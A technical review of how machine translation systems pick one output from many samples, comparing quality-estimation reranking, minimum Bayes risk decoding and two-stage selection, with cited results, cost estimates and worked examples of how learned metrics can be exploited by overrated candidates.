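# Choosing among machine translations by quality estimation, by agreement with other samples, or by both, and how each can be exploited

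## How a system picks one translation from many samples

Neural networks now do most machine translation. Some are built for translation alone and others are general-purpose large language models, but nearly all of them generate a translation one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given a source sentence x, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The system appends a token and repeats the step until it reaches an end marker. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole translation y, written p(y | x). Every string of target-language tokens has a probability, including nonsense and the empty string, so the system also needs a rule for choosing which string to give the user, a step called decoding.

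The obvious rule is to output the most probable string, but there are too many strings to enumerate, so systems approximate it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps several of the best partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search that finds the most probable string and ran it on 2,169 English–German news sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable output was the empty string. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 under beam search to 2.1 under exact search, which suggests that beam search had worked well partly because it failed to find the most probable string.

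Each additional token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, which favours short strings. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) points to label smoothing, a common training technique that strengthens this effect. It moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others, which lowers the probability of each token in the human translation by about five percentage points. Over a long sentence, these reductions compound until the empty string is more probable than the human translation.

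In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued that such findings count against the rule of picking the most probable translation, not against the models. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence and added up the probability of the distinct ones. The total averaged 6.9% to 9.1% for news text between English and German, and stayed below 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. With probability spread this thinly, the most probable string is close to arbitrary. The samples were decent, though. On METEOR, another overlap score, one random English-to-German sample averaged 20.5, beam search 34.9, and the best of 30 samples, chosen by comparison with the human translation, 35.7. So the 30 samples typically included a translation that scored slightly higher than the beam search output, but a system would have to find it without the human translation.

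The networks in these two studies are tiny by current standards, and the empty-string result may not carry over to a large language model. The case for sampling a pool of translations doesn't depend on that result. A larger pool is more likely to contain a better translation, though generating more samples takes more computation (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026, *When is more search useful?*).

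The N translations that a system samples form its candidate pool, and the sampling method also affects their quality. Sampling directly from the model's distribution produces many poor translations. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) shows one step of an English–German translation at which only five of 32,000 tokens reached a probability of 0.02. The rest together held 21.4% of the probability, so about one draw in five would pick one of these unlikely tokens. The paper recommends epsilon sampling, which discards every token below a fixed probability threshold and samples from the remainder. Raising the temperature, another sampling setting, flattens the distribution, which makes the pool more varied but also more likely to contain errors.

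### Human ratings and the metrics trained on them

To pick the best translation in the pool without a human translation to compare against, the system needs a score that stands in for a human judge. Researchers build such scores from human ratings and later use human ratings to check the translations chosen with them, so the rating scales affect both steps.

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three scales used at WMT, the annual machine translation conference whose shared tasks supply most of the data. In direct assessment (DA), a rater, usually not an expert, gives each translation a number from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks each span of text that contains an error and labels it by type and severity, and fixed weights turn the marks into a score. Error span annotation (ESA), new in 2024,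 combines the two by having an expert mark the error spans and then give an overall number from 0 to 100. WMT's MQM raters worked from the source text without a reference translation.

MQM scores need careful reading because papers calculate them differently. Freitag and colleagues give 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation, so a translation with one major error, two minor errors and a misplaced comma scores 7.1, and lower is better. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) also reports MQM as a penalty, from 0 to 25. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, weight minor, major and critical errors 1, 5 and 10, regardless of type, but report a score where higher is better. Their English–German human references score 97.04. They also asked translators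 for simple ratings from 1 (no overlap in meaning with the source) to 5 (equivalent and natural).

| Scale | What the rater does | Range | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Gives one overall number | 0 to 100 | Higher |
| ESA | Marks error spans, then gives one overall number | 0 to 100 | Higher |
| MQM as a penalty (Freitag and colleagues; Kovacs and colleagues) | Marks error spans by type and severity | From 0, often capped at 25 | Lower |
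| MQM as a quality score (Fernandes and colleagues) | Marks error spans by type and severity | Human references at 97 to 99 | Higher |
| Five-point rubric (Fernandes and colleagues) | Judges meaning and naturalness together | 1 to 5 | Higher |

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the words or characters a translation shares with a reference, so they give lower scores to correct translations that are worded differently. A learned metric instead uses a pretrained language model fine-tuned to predict the score a human rater would give. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) introduced an early example, BLEURT. They further trained the language model BERT on synthetic sentence pairs, then fine-tuned it on human ratings. According to the survey *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022), they made the synthetic pairs by damaging Wikipedia sentences, either by dropping words, refilling blanks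 or translating the sentences into another language and back.

MetricX, a family of metrics from Google, was trained similarly, first on DA scores, which are plentiful but noisy, and then on a mixture of DA scores and the scarcer MQM scores. For *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) also added artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because learned metrics did not reliably catch them.

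Learned metrics differ in the inputs they take. Reference-based metrics, such as BLEURT, COMET-22, XCOMET and the main MetricX models, score a candidate against a reference translation. In this report, u(y, r) denotes such a metric, the utility of candidate y given reference r.

 

Some of these metrics also take the source sentence as input. BLEURT compares the candidate only with the reference, as did MetricX until MetricX-24 added the source. The 2020 version of COMET, which Fernandes and colleagues used, takes both the source and the reference. COMET-22 and XCOMET are later models in the same family. If a metric doesn't take the source, the source can affect the score only through the reference.

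A reference-free metric, also called a quality estimation (QE) metric, takes only the source and the candidate as input, written QE(x, y). The QE metrics that recur in this literature are COMET-QE, CometKiwi and MetricX-QE. They are closely related to reference-based metrics. Since 2024 a single MetricX model has worked with or without a reference, and both kinds of metric are trained largely on the same human ratings.

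### Three selection rules

QE reranking scores each candidate by itself and takes the top one. Write C for the candidate pool:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{QE}} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; QE(x, y)$$

Fernandes and colleagues call this a fixed reranker when it uses a single metric. They also built a tuned reranker, which scores each translation by a weighted sum of several QE scores and the model's own log-probability. They fitted the weights on separate data to maximise a reference-based metric. Like the fixed reranker, the tuned one needs no reference at translation time.

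Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric even though no reference exists. Ideally one would choose the candidate with the highest average utility over all the translations that competent humans might write. Nobody knows that distribution, so the method puts the translation model's distribution in its place, and then approximates the model's distribution by a finite set R of samples. Each sample in R serves as a pseudo-reference:

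$$\hat{y}_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} u(y, r)$$

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the sample most similar to the others, as measured by a utility metric u. Eikema and Aziz note that it reduces to the older rule of choosing the most probable string if u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

Two-stage selection keeps the M candidates with the highest QE scores, a shortlist C_M, and runs MBR decoding inside it:

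$$\hat{y}_{\text{two-stage}} = \arg\max_{y \in C_M} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{r \in C_M} u(y, r)$$

All three formulas assume that higher scores are better. MetricX predicts an error penalty, so a system that uses it takes the minimum instead.

Each rule can pick a different translation from the same pool, as the invented numbers in the next table illustrate. Each of the four samples, A to D, has a QE score and a utility against every sample, including itself. The two-stage rule keeps M = 3 samples.

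| Candidate | QE score | u against A | u against B | u against C | u against D | Mean over all four | Mean over A, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.738 | 0.700 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 | **0.775** | dropped |
| C | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.750 | **0.733** |
| D | **0.90** | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.588 | 0.633 |

QE reranking returns D, the outlier with the highest QE score. MBR decoding returns B, which is most similar to the other samples. Two-stage selection drops B for its low QE score and returns C.

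In the MBR formula, a sample can serve as a candidate for selection and as a pseudo-reference, which contributes one term to the average score of each other candidate. Most systems use the same samples for both roles (C = R). Freitag and colleagues point out that enlarging this set raises the best available score by adding candidates and makes each average less noisy by adding pseudo-references. They also keep duplicates, so an output the model produces often counts several times as a pseudo-reference. In two-stage selection as defined above, the QE metric removes samples from both roles. The two sets can also differ, and other designs in the literature use a QE metric to filter only the pseudo-references.

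The rules differ greatly in how much computation they need. For a pool of N = 128, the size that Kovacs and colleagues used, QE reranking takes 128 metric calls, one per candidate. MBR decoding compares every candidate with every pseudo-reference, which takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 calls. Two-stage selection with a shortlist of M = 32 takes 128 calls for the filter and 32 × 32 = 1,024 for the comparison, 1,152 in total, or about 7% of the MBR figure. (Keeping all 128 samples as pseudo-references for the 32 shortlisted candidates would bring the total to 4,224.) At N = 1,024, the pool that Garcia Gilabert and colleagues drew for each sentence, full MBR decoding takes more than a million calls per sentence. The number of calls is only a rough guide to running time, since metrics differ in size, some implementations reuse intermediate results, and generating the samples also takes time.

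### Exploits and the size of the pool

Learned metrics make many mistakes on single sentences. On the English–German data from WMT 2024, the reference-based version of MetricX-25 ranked pairs of translations in the same order as human ratings 55.7% of the time, accounting for ties, and the QE version did so 55.0% of the time. These errors do limited damage when a researcher averages scores over a whole test set, but they matter more when a system uses the scores to pick one translation. If a metric's score is true quality plus an error, the candidate with the highest score tends to have both high quality and an error in its favour.

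An exploit is an output that a metric rates much higher than human raters do, so selecting by that metric favours it. The translation model produces the output by chance, and the selection rule picks it. In a Chinese example from Kovacs and colleagues, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with XCOMET picked a fluent English version in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. XCOMET gave this version 1.000, the highest score among those compared, while the human rater deducted 10 points for accuracy. Kovacs and colleagues call metric gains without quality gains reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, and Freitag and colleagues write of "reward over-fitting".

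Exploits can be common among a system's outputs even when they are rare among its samples. Suppose that 1% of samples are exploits, that samples are independent, and that the system always picks an exploit when the pool contains one. A system that outputs a single random sample returns an exploit 1% of the time. A system that picks from N samples returns one with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 8% for a pool of 8, 28% for 32, 72% for 128, and nearly 100% for 1,024.

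The assumption that an exploit always wins is the weakest of the three. If exploits won in only half the pools that contained one, they would still win in 36% of pools of 128 samples, far above 1%. Real rates will vary by sentence, since rare names and ambiguous phrases make errors more likely. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a good translation, so we can't tell from this arithmetic whether enlarging the pool helps or hurts on balance.

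The selection rule also determines what counts as an exploit. Under QE reranking, an output needs only a high QE(x, y), regardless of the other samples. Under MBR decoding, it needs a high average utility across all the pseudo-references. Under two-stage selection, it must pass the QE filter and then win the comparison among the remaining candidates.

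## The view that a quality-estimation model alone should choose

One argument for QE reranking is that it can correct errors that most of the samples share. Take the sentence "They moved the meeting up to Tuesday", which in American English means the meeting will be earlier than planned. Suppose seven of ten sampled translations say the meeting was postponed and three get it right. Suppose the utility is 0.9 between translations with the same reading and 0.7 otherwise. The wrong translations then average 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the right ones average 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76, so MBR decoding picks a wrong one. Drawing more samples won't help if the model makes this mistake 70% of the time. A QE metric instead compares each candidate with the English sentence. If it scores the correct reading even slightly higher, QE reranking will pick a correct translation as long as the pool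 contains one.

An unusually good candidate may differ from most samples, for example by translating an idiom naturally where they translate it word for word. This low similarity counts against it under MBR decoding but doesn't affect its QE score.

These arguments assume that the QE metric reacts to the difference in question, but metrics barely react to some kinds of error, such as a changed digit. The arguments are also weaker when the utility takes the source as an input, as COMET-22 does, because the utility can then penalize a mistranslation that the pseudo-references repeat.

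QE reranking also doesn't need the samples to be good references. Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter in *Unveiling the Power of Source*. They drew 400 English–German translations per sentence from a conventional translation model without discarding unlikely tokens, which gave a very poor pool. On XCOMET, where higher is better, QE reranking scored 61.1 and MBR decoding 45.4. When they kept only the 17 pseudo-references with the best QE scores, MBR decoding rose to 58.4. Beam search scored 84.9, so nobody would use this pool in practice, but bad pseudo-references clearly made MBR decoding choose worse translations here.

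### How close reference-free metrics come

Human references still make metrics more accurate. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that reference-based metrics, including some that only compare strings, ranked among the best in WMT's 2025 evaluation task. The organisers' findings paper has "references still help" in its title. But the gap can be small. It was only 0.7 percentage points between the two versions of MetricX-25 on English–German pairs. Juraska and colleagues submitted a hybrid that was slightly less accurate than the reference-based version because some test languages had no references.

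The gap was wider three years earlier. On the 2022 English–German ratings, COMET-22 ranked 59.4% of translation pairs in the same order as human raters, while CometKiwi, a related metric that doesn't use a reference translation, did so for 57.2%. Both the test data and the metrics changed in between, so this is only rough evidence that the gap has narrowed.

A translation system has no human reference when it chooses, so the more relevant comparison is between a QE metric and a reference-based metric that uses machine translations as references. *Quality Estimation using Minimum Bayes Risk* (Naskar, Deutsch and Freitag, 2023) introduces a metric, MBR-QE, that allows this comparison. It scores a translation by using MetricX to compare it with each of 256 other translations of the same source, generated by a separate system, and averaging the results. It computes this average directly rather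 than predicting it with a trained model. MBR-QE is therefore a reference-free metric that measures agreement with another system's output.

| Metric (2022 ratings) | Reference | English–German accuracy | Chinese–English accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | None | 57.2% | 50.9% |
| MBR-QE with MetricX | 256 machine translations | 59.8% | 53.1% |
| COMET-22 | Human | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| MetricX | Human | 60.5% | 54.4% |

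These results count against relying on a QE metric alone, since machine-made references recovered most of the benefit of human ones. But MetricX was also the stronger metric, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of machine-made references from that of a better model. When Naskar and colleagues replaced MetricX with BLEURT and took the references from PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, accuracy fell to 56.2% and 48.3%, below CometKiwi's. CometKiwi also had the higher linear correlation with Chinese–English ratings (0.51 against 0.45). A better test would run one model, such as MetricX-25, with and without machine-made references.

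MBR-QE also suggests that another system's translations could give a QE metric some information about agreement, without relying on the translation model's own samples. Those translations would not support an error that only the translation model makes, though they would still support an error common to both systems. Using 64 references worked about as well as using 256.

### Averaging over paraphrased sources

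MBR decoding differs from QE reranking in that it compares candidates with other samples and also in that it averages many scores. Lyu and colleagues separated these by averaging QE scores over different wordings of the source, a method they call source-based MBR decoding. It works as follows:

1. Generate a pool of candidate translations, as for any other rule.
2. Paraphrase the source sentence 16 times with a model fine-tuned for that purpose.
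3. Score every candidate against the original source and each paraphrase with a QE metric (here CometKiwi).
4. Average each candidate's 17 scores and output the candidate with the highest average.

If X is the set that contains the source and its paraphrases, the rule is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{source}} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x' \in X} QE(x', y)$$

When X contains only the original source, this is ordinary QE reranking, and the other translations in the pool do not affect a candidate's score.

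The next table shows the results on WMT's 2023 test sets. The candidates were 400 beam search outputs for the conventional models and 128 samples for the language model, TowerInstruct-13B. Each cell gives the XCOMET score (higher is better), then the MetricX score (lower is better).

| Translation model | Languages | QE reranking | Source-based MBR | Standard MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, little training data | English–German | 65.6 / 10.34 | 66.4 / 10.19 | 63.8 / 11.05 |
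| Conventional, little training data | English–Russian | 74.7 / 7.81 | 75.0 / 7.76 | 70.7 / 9.01 |
| Conventional, much training data | English–German | 86.5 / 3.22 | 86.7 / 3.09 | 85.7 / 3.50 |
| Conventional, much training data | English–Russian | 86.2 / 4.27 | 86.5 / 4.14 | 85.0 / 5.17 |
| Language model | English–German | 88.8 / 2.56 | 89.5 / 2.44 | 89.2 / 2.46 |
| Language model | English–Russian | 91.7 / 2.34 | 92.1 / 2.20 | 91.3 / 2.35 |
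| Language model | Chinese–English | 90.6 / 1.89 | 90.7 / 1.87 | 90.4 / 1.90 |

Source-based MBR beat QE reranking on both metrics in every row. The gains were small, between 0.06 and 0.73 XCOMET points, but statistically significant on XCOMET in all seven rows and on MetricX in six, without correction for multiple tests. Both rules used CometKiwi, so the gains must come from the averaging, and at least some of the benefit of averaging is therefore available without pseudo-references. Five paraphrases gave most of the English–German improvement, and going from 16 to 32 added almost nothing.

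The comparison with standard MBR is harder to interpret because standard MBR used a different metric, COMET-22. Even so, QE reranking led by the most where the translation model was weakest. With the language model, the lead shrank to almost nothing, and for English–German standard MBR was ahead. Lyu and colleagues attribute the language model results to better pseudo-references.

They suspect that paraphrases help because a QE score depends too much on the source's exact wording. As evidence, they report that the chosen translation's average score against the original source fell from 81.3 to 80.5 as they added paraphrases. But no other rule could have raised that score, because QE reranking already picks the candidate that scores highest against the original source. XCOMET and MetricX scores improved as it fell, which is more useful evidence.

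Averaging can only remove errors that vary with the wording of the source. If CometKiwi overrates a candidate by the same amount against every paraphrase, the average contains the whole error. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their method might even favour "universal translations", texts that a metric scores highly whatever the source. They used no human raters, and their evaluation metrics share some training data with CometKiwi. In one case, English–German with the language model, BLEU instead fell sharply, from 39.8 with beam search to 29.4 with QE reranking and 27.2 with source-based MBR. BLEU penalises valid rewording, which may explain some of the drop, but MetricX also rated QE reranking slightly worse than beam search there (2.56 against 2.47).

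Lyu and colleagues also tried making the alternative sources by back-translating the model's most probable translation in 16 ways. With the conventional models, this did worse than ordinary QE reranking in all four comparisons. They note that back-translations vary less in wording than paraphrases do. Another possible reason is that any error in the first translation ends up in all 16 new sources, which brings back the dependence on the translation model that QE reranking avoids. The losses were largest for the models with little training data, as expected under this explanation.

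### What the candidates cost

QE reranking needs far fewer metric calls than MBR decoding, but this saves little of the total time when generating the candidates takes much longer than choosing among them. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, timed both steps for three language models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with 512 candidates per sentence. Generating the candidates took 53.5 seconds per sentence on average, and MBR decoding with COMET-22 took 1.4 seconds. Even a selection rule that took no time would have saved less than 3% of the total.

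MBR decoding is this fast with COMET-22 because the metric encodes each sentence once, and a small network then makes the 262,144 comparisons using the stored encodings. A metric that has to process both texts together can't do this. If such a metric took one millisecond per pair, MBR decoding would take 262 seconds, about five times as long as generating the candidates, while QE reranking would take half a second. Chen and colleagues left MetricX out of their selection experiments because it required too much computation. Saving computation is therefore a strong reason to prefer QE reranking when the metric is large, but a weak one when it is COMET-22. Source-based MBR loses much of QE reranking's speed advantage. In the timings by Lyu and colleagues, it took about 3.7 seconds per sentence, against 0.21 for QE reranking, and was also slower than an optimised version of standard MBR.

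When generating candidates takes most of the time, the obvious way to save time is to generate fewer. Many sentences don't need a large pool. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues measured how quality grew with pool size, up to 1,024 candidates. With TowerPlus-2B, a small translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of their total improvement by 128 candidates. The rest kept improving, so a fixed pool size is too large for some sentences and too small for others.

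Chen and colleagues propose a stopping rule called QUIT. The system generates eight candidates at a time and records the best selection score after each batch. After every eight batches, it checks how much that score varied across them. If the variation is at most 0.001, it stops and outputs its current choice; otherwise it continues, up to 512 candidates.

QUIT saves more time with QE reranking than with MBR decoding. A new candidate can't change the QE score of an old one, so the best score changes only when a better candidate appears. Under MBR decoding, each new sample is also a new pseudo-reference, which shifts the scores of existing candidates and delays stopping. The system stopped after 129 candidates on average with QE reranking and 252 with MBR decoding. Stopping early made the whole process 3.4 to 4.1 times faster for QE reranking and 1.5 to 2.7 times faster for MBR decoding,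 with little change in most automatic quality scores.

This supports QE reranking on efficiency better than the number of metric calls does, but MBR decoding also stopped after about 133 candidates when QUIT checked every four batches instead of eight, and quality scores barely changed for the two specialised translation models. A stable QE score is also a weak sign that the search has finished. Chen and colleagues tested how well variation in the best score predicted the change in quality from stopping early. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.16 for QE reranking and 0.36 for MBR decoding.

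Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found something similar when they tried to predict which sentences would gain most from going from 8 to 256 candidates. The stability of the best score was a poor predictor. For MBR decoding, the variety of meaning among the candidates was a better one, and the system can calculate it from the comparisons it has already made. They measured the gains with COMET-22, the same metric that MBR decoding was maximising, which probably made the gains easier to predict. LAND, another recent method, was designed for QE reranking. It models the spread of scores for each sentence and draws more samples where the model predicts that the best score will improve.

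### A single score with nothing to check it

The main objection to QE reranking is that it relies on a single score. If the metric badly overrates one candidate, nothing corrects the error, and this risk grows with the number of candidates. Chen and colleagues' results for Hy-MT2, the strongest of their three translation models, fit this pattern. They scored the chosen translations with GEMBA, in which a language model marks errors in the style of MQM. GEMBA scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

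| When generation stopped (Hy-MT2, WMT 2024) | CometKiwi, QE reranking | MetricX, QE reranking | GEMBA, QE reranking | GEMBA, MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUIT, checking every 2 batches | 0.825 | 3.00 | −1.98 | −1.82 |
| QUIT, checking every 8 batches | 0.832 | 2.96 | −2.06 | −1.79 |
| At 512 candidates | 0.837 | 2.98 | −2.37 | −1.79 |

As the pool grew, the translations chosen by QE reranking got better CometKiwi scores but worse GEMBA scores. Their MetricX scores hardly changed, so the evidence of harm rests on GEMBA, which is also an automatic judge. For the weakest model, Qwen3-8B, the GEMBA score under QE reranking instead improved from −8.37 to −7.91 with the larger pool. This may be because a weak model's samples differ a lot in quality, so even a rough metric can find better ones. When nearly all the samples are good, metric error accounts for more of the difference between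 their QE scores.

Supporters of QE reranking have several replies. A system can stop early, which for Hy-MT2 took less computation and gave better translations according to GEMBA. It can average over paraphrases of the source, though that leaves any error that doesn't depend on the source's wording. It can also combine several QE metrics, as in the tuned reranker of Fernandes and colleagues, so that a bad translation has to score well on more than one of them to be chosen. *In the Blind* describes a more elaborate version, in which three reference-free metrics score the output of seven models and a language model repairs the chosen translation where it is weak.

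Their broadest reply is that MBR decoding also relies on a learned metric. Naskar and colleagues warn that any bias in the utility carries over into the averaged score. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the task's organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), cautioned that automatic rankings may favour systems that use either QE reranking or MBR decoding, and they left the official ranking to human raters. Comparing a candidate with other samples adds a check, but that check depends on the quality of the samples, and in the meeting example it would lead the system to choose the wrong day.

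## The view that agreement with other samples should choose

Supporters of MBR decoding can grant that it repeats mistakes most of the samples share. Their case rests on bad translations that turn up only once or twice in a pool. A metric may overrate such a translation, but MBR decoding penalizes it for resembling few of the other samples.

### A consensus among likely translations

MBR decoding came to machine translation from speech recognition, before neural networks became the standard approach. Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, had a system list its 1,000 most probable English translations of each Chinese sentence. For each translation, they computed the average loss (one minus BLEU, for instance) against the whole list, giving more weight to the more probable translations. The system then output the translation with the lowest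 average loss, which they called a consensus translation.

They objected that choosing the most probable string amounts to using a loss that penalizes a near miss as much as nonsense. Their main aim was to tune a system to whichever metric would later be used to evaluate it. They did not address resistance to exploits, and a system tuned to a metric may well reproduce the metric's errors.

Eikema and Aziz replaced the list of most probable translations with random samples, which matched human translations more closely in length and word choice than beam search output did. They also used the empty string to make the argument about oddities explicit. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences had at least one empty translation among 1,000 samples, and those sentences had 1.2 on average. For many sentences all 1,000 samples differed, so a good translation can appear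 just once, like the empty string. Comparing samples, unlike counting them, can still separate the two because the empty string resembles none of the others.

In their tests, MBR decoding had mixed results against beam search. With 30 samples, it scored 34.9 METEOR points to beam search's 31.3 when translating into Nepali, and 34.8 to 30.3 into Sinhala. It scored slightly lower than beam search when translating out of those languages, and the gap was larger from English into German (31.5 to 34.9). METEOR was both the utility and the evaluation metric, which should have favoured MBR decoding.

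### Human ratings with a learned utility

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, were the first to use neural metrics as the utility and to have professional translators rate the results. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a 375-million-parameter translation model and ran MBR decoding with five utilities: BLEU, chrF (which measures character overlap), YiSi (which compares word representations from BERT) and two versions of BLEURT. Nine translators marked errors under MQM, used here as a penalty score, so lower is better.

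| Output | BLEU, English–German | MQM, English–German | MQM, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 1.661 | 0.272 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 0.388 | 0.447 |

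The two BLEURT versions cut the penalty for translations into German by 23% and 18% relative to beam search, both statistically significant reductions. They also did better for translations into English, but not significantly. The human translation came last into English because it contained critical errors. With BLEURT v0.2, major terminology errors in the German output fell from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7.

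The choice of utility mattered a great deal. MBR decoding with BLEU produced almost the same text as beam search, with a BLEU overlap of 77.0, compared with 39.8 for BLEURT v0.2. The raters preferred the translations that BLEU scored lowest. These results show that agreement under a good metric could beat beam search, but they come from a small model of its time and are little evidence of how large the gain would be today.

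The same study gives the most direct early evidence against QE reranking. Three professional translators rated English–German output from 0 to 6 (best). MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 scored 4.67 and beam search 4.47. QE reranking of the same samples scored 4.05 with the 2020 version of COMET-QE and 3.44 with the 2021 version. QE reranking chose some translations that had crucial errors or were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that comparison with the other samples works as a "safety mechanism" that QE reranking lacks.

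The test put QE reranking at a disadvantage because the samples came straight from the model's distribution, with unlikely tokens left in, and the QE metrics were early ones. BLEURT v0.2 also had an advantage, since its developers had trained it on random sentence pairs to score very bad translations more accurately. But that training can't explain the whole difference from beam search, because BLEURT v0.1 didn't have it and did about as well in the MQM ratings.

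Another experiment compared pseudo-references with a real reference. The researchers had two human translations of each English sentence, and they ranked the 1,000 samples by BLEURT score against one of them. The median rank was 8 for the MBR choice, 18 for the sample most similar to the other human translation, and 181 for the beam search output. Averaging over 1,000 machine translations predicted the score against an unseen human translation better than a single human translation did. However, the experiment used BLEURT both to select samples and to rank them, so a candidate that BLEURT overrates regardless of the reference would do well in both steps.

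MBR decoding failed when the samples came from a weaker model with 93 million parameters. It still scored higher than beam search on BLEURT against the human reference, 70.5 to 69.7, but human raters scored it much lower, 3.55 to 4.31. This is how exploitation of a metric shows up in averages. A weak model may produce so many bad translations that they raise one another's scores.

### Why an odd candidate loses

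A simple model shows when comparison helps. Split the utility into two parts:

$$u(y, r) = s(y, r) + b(y)$$

Here s(y, r) depends on both texts and measures how well the candidate matches the pseudo-reference. The candidate-side bias b(y) is an error in the candidate's favour that stays the same whatever the reference. A metric might, for instance, overrate every candidate in a formal style. Averaging over the pseudo-references gives

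$$\frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} u(y, r) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} s(y, r) + b(y)$$

Averaging leaves the bias unchanged, however many pseudo-references the system uses. MBR decoding's protection against this kind of error comes from the other term, s. An odd candidate has a low s against ordinary samples, so it can win only if its bias makes up the difference.

Suppose that a share p of the pool has some flaw and the rest is sound. Two translations from the same group have a similarity of 0.9, and two from different groups 0.4. The metric overrates the flawed ones by b and has no bias towards the others. The averages are then:

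- flawed: 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) + b = 0.4 + 0.5p + b
- sound: 0.9(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.9 − 0.5p

The flawed group wins only if its share of the pool, p, exceeds 0.5 − b, which is 30% when b = 0.2. At that value of b, if 10% of the pool is flawed, the flawed translations average 0.65 and the sound ones 0.85, so a sound translation wins.

QE reranking scores each translation without comparing it to the other samples. Suppose a QE metric partly detects a flaw and, without bias, would give 0.85 to a sound translation and 0.75 to a flawed one. A bias of 0.2 toward the flawed translation raises its score to 0.95, so it wins even if every other sample is sound. A QE metric that deducted 0.5 for the flaw would rank the sound translation higher despite the bias, but it would have to detect the flaw. Under MBR decoding, a flawed translation loses points for differing from the other samples, whether or not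 the metric detects the flaw.

A larger pool makes QE reranking riskier, because a single sample that exploits the QE model can win. In the two-group example, MBR decoding goes wrong only if flawed samples exceed 30% of the pool. If each sample has a 10% chance of being flawed, that happens in 3.8% of pools of 8 and in under 0.1% of pools of 32. So when flaws are rare and the bias is moderate, more samples make MBR decoding safer.

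This relies on the bias staying moderate. If one sample in a thousand had a bias large enough to win on its own, a pool of 1,024 would contain such a sample about 64% of the time. MBR decoding would then be vulnerable when pools are large, much as QE reranking is.

### Where the protection ends

The example generalises easily. Call the difference between similarity within a group and similarity across groups the gap g, which was 0.5 above. The flawed group wins if

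$$p > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{2g}$$

The next table gives the share of the pool that flawed translations must exceed to win.

| Gap between the groups | b = 0 | b = 0.05 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | Any share wins |
| 0.05 | 50% | Any share wins | Any share wins | Any share wins |

Even with an unbiased metric, MBR decoding chooses a wrong translation when more than half the pool shares an error, as in the meeting example, where the gap was 0.2 and 70% of the samples had the wrong day. With the same gap and a bias of 0.1 towards the wrong reading, it would choose wrongly if just over a quarter of the samples shared the error. MBR decoding is therefore least able to remove errors that a model makes often, such as a consistent misreading of an idiom.

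A single sample can win if its bias exceeds the gap. Freitag and colleagues similarly warned that a metric may be unreliable on candidates unlike those its designers had in mind. Agreement doesn't always prevent exploits, since MBR decoding with XCOMET chose the false claim that a seller's item was out of stock. We can't tell from that one case whether a large bias, a small gap or support from similar samples was responsible.

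The gap matters as much as the bias, and it depends on the utility, because MBR decoding can only use differences that its utility can measure. If a metric barely registers a changed digit, translations with the right and wrong numbers get nearly the same similarity to every pseudo-reference, and a tiny bias determines which is chosen. When the method was new, Kumar and Byrne gave an example of this problem with two English versions of a Chinese sentence about Guangdong's exports. One contains the verb "exported", while the other has a possessive in its place and is not a complete sentence. Against their reference, both score 26.4 on BLEU, and they also tie on two measures of word errors. A loss that compares parse trees separates them, with error rates of 65.4% and 92.3%.

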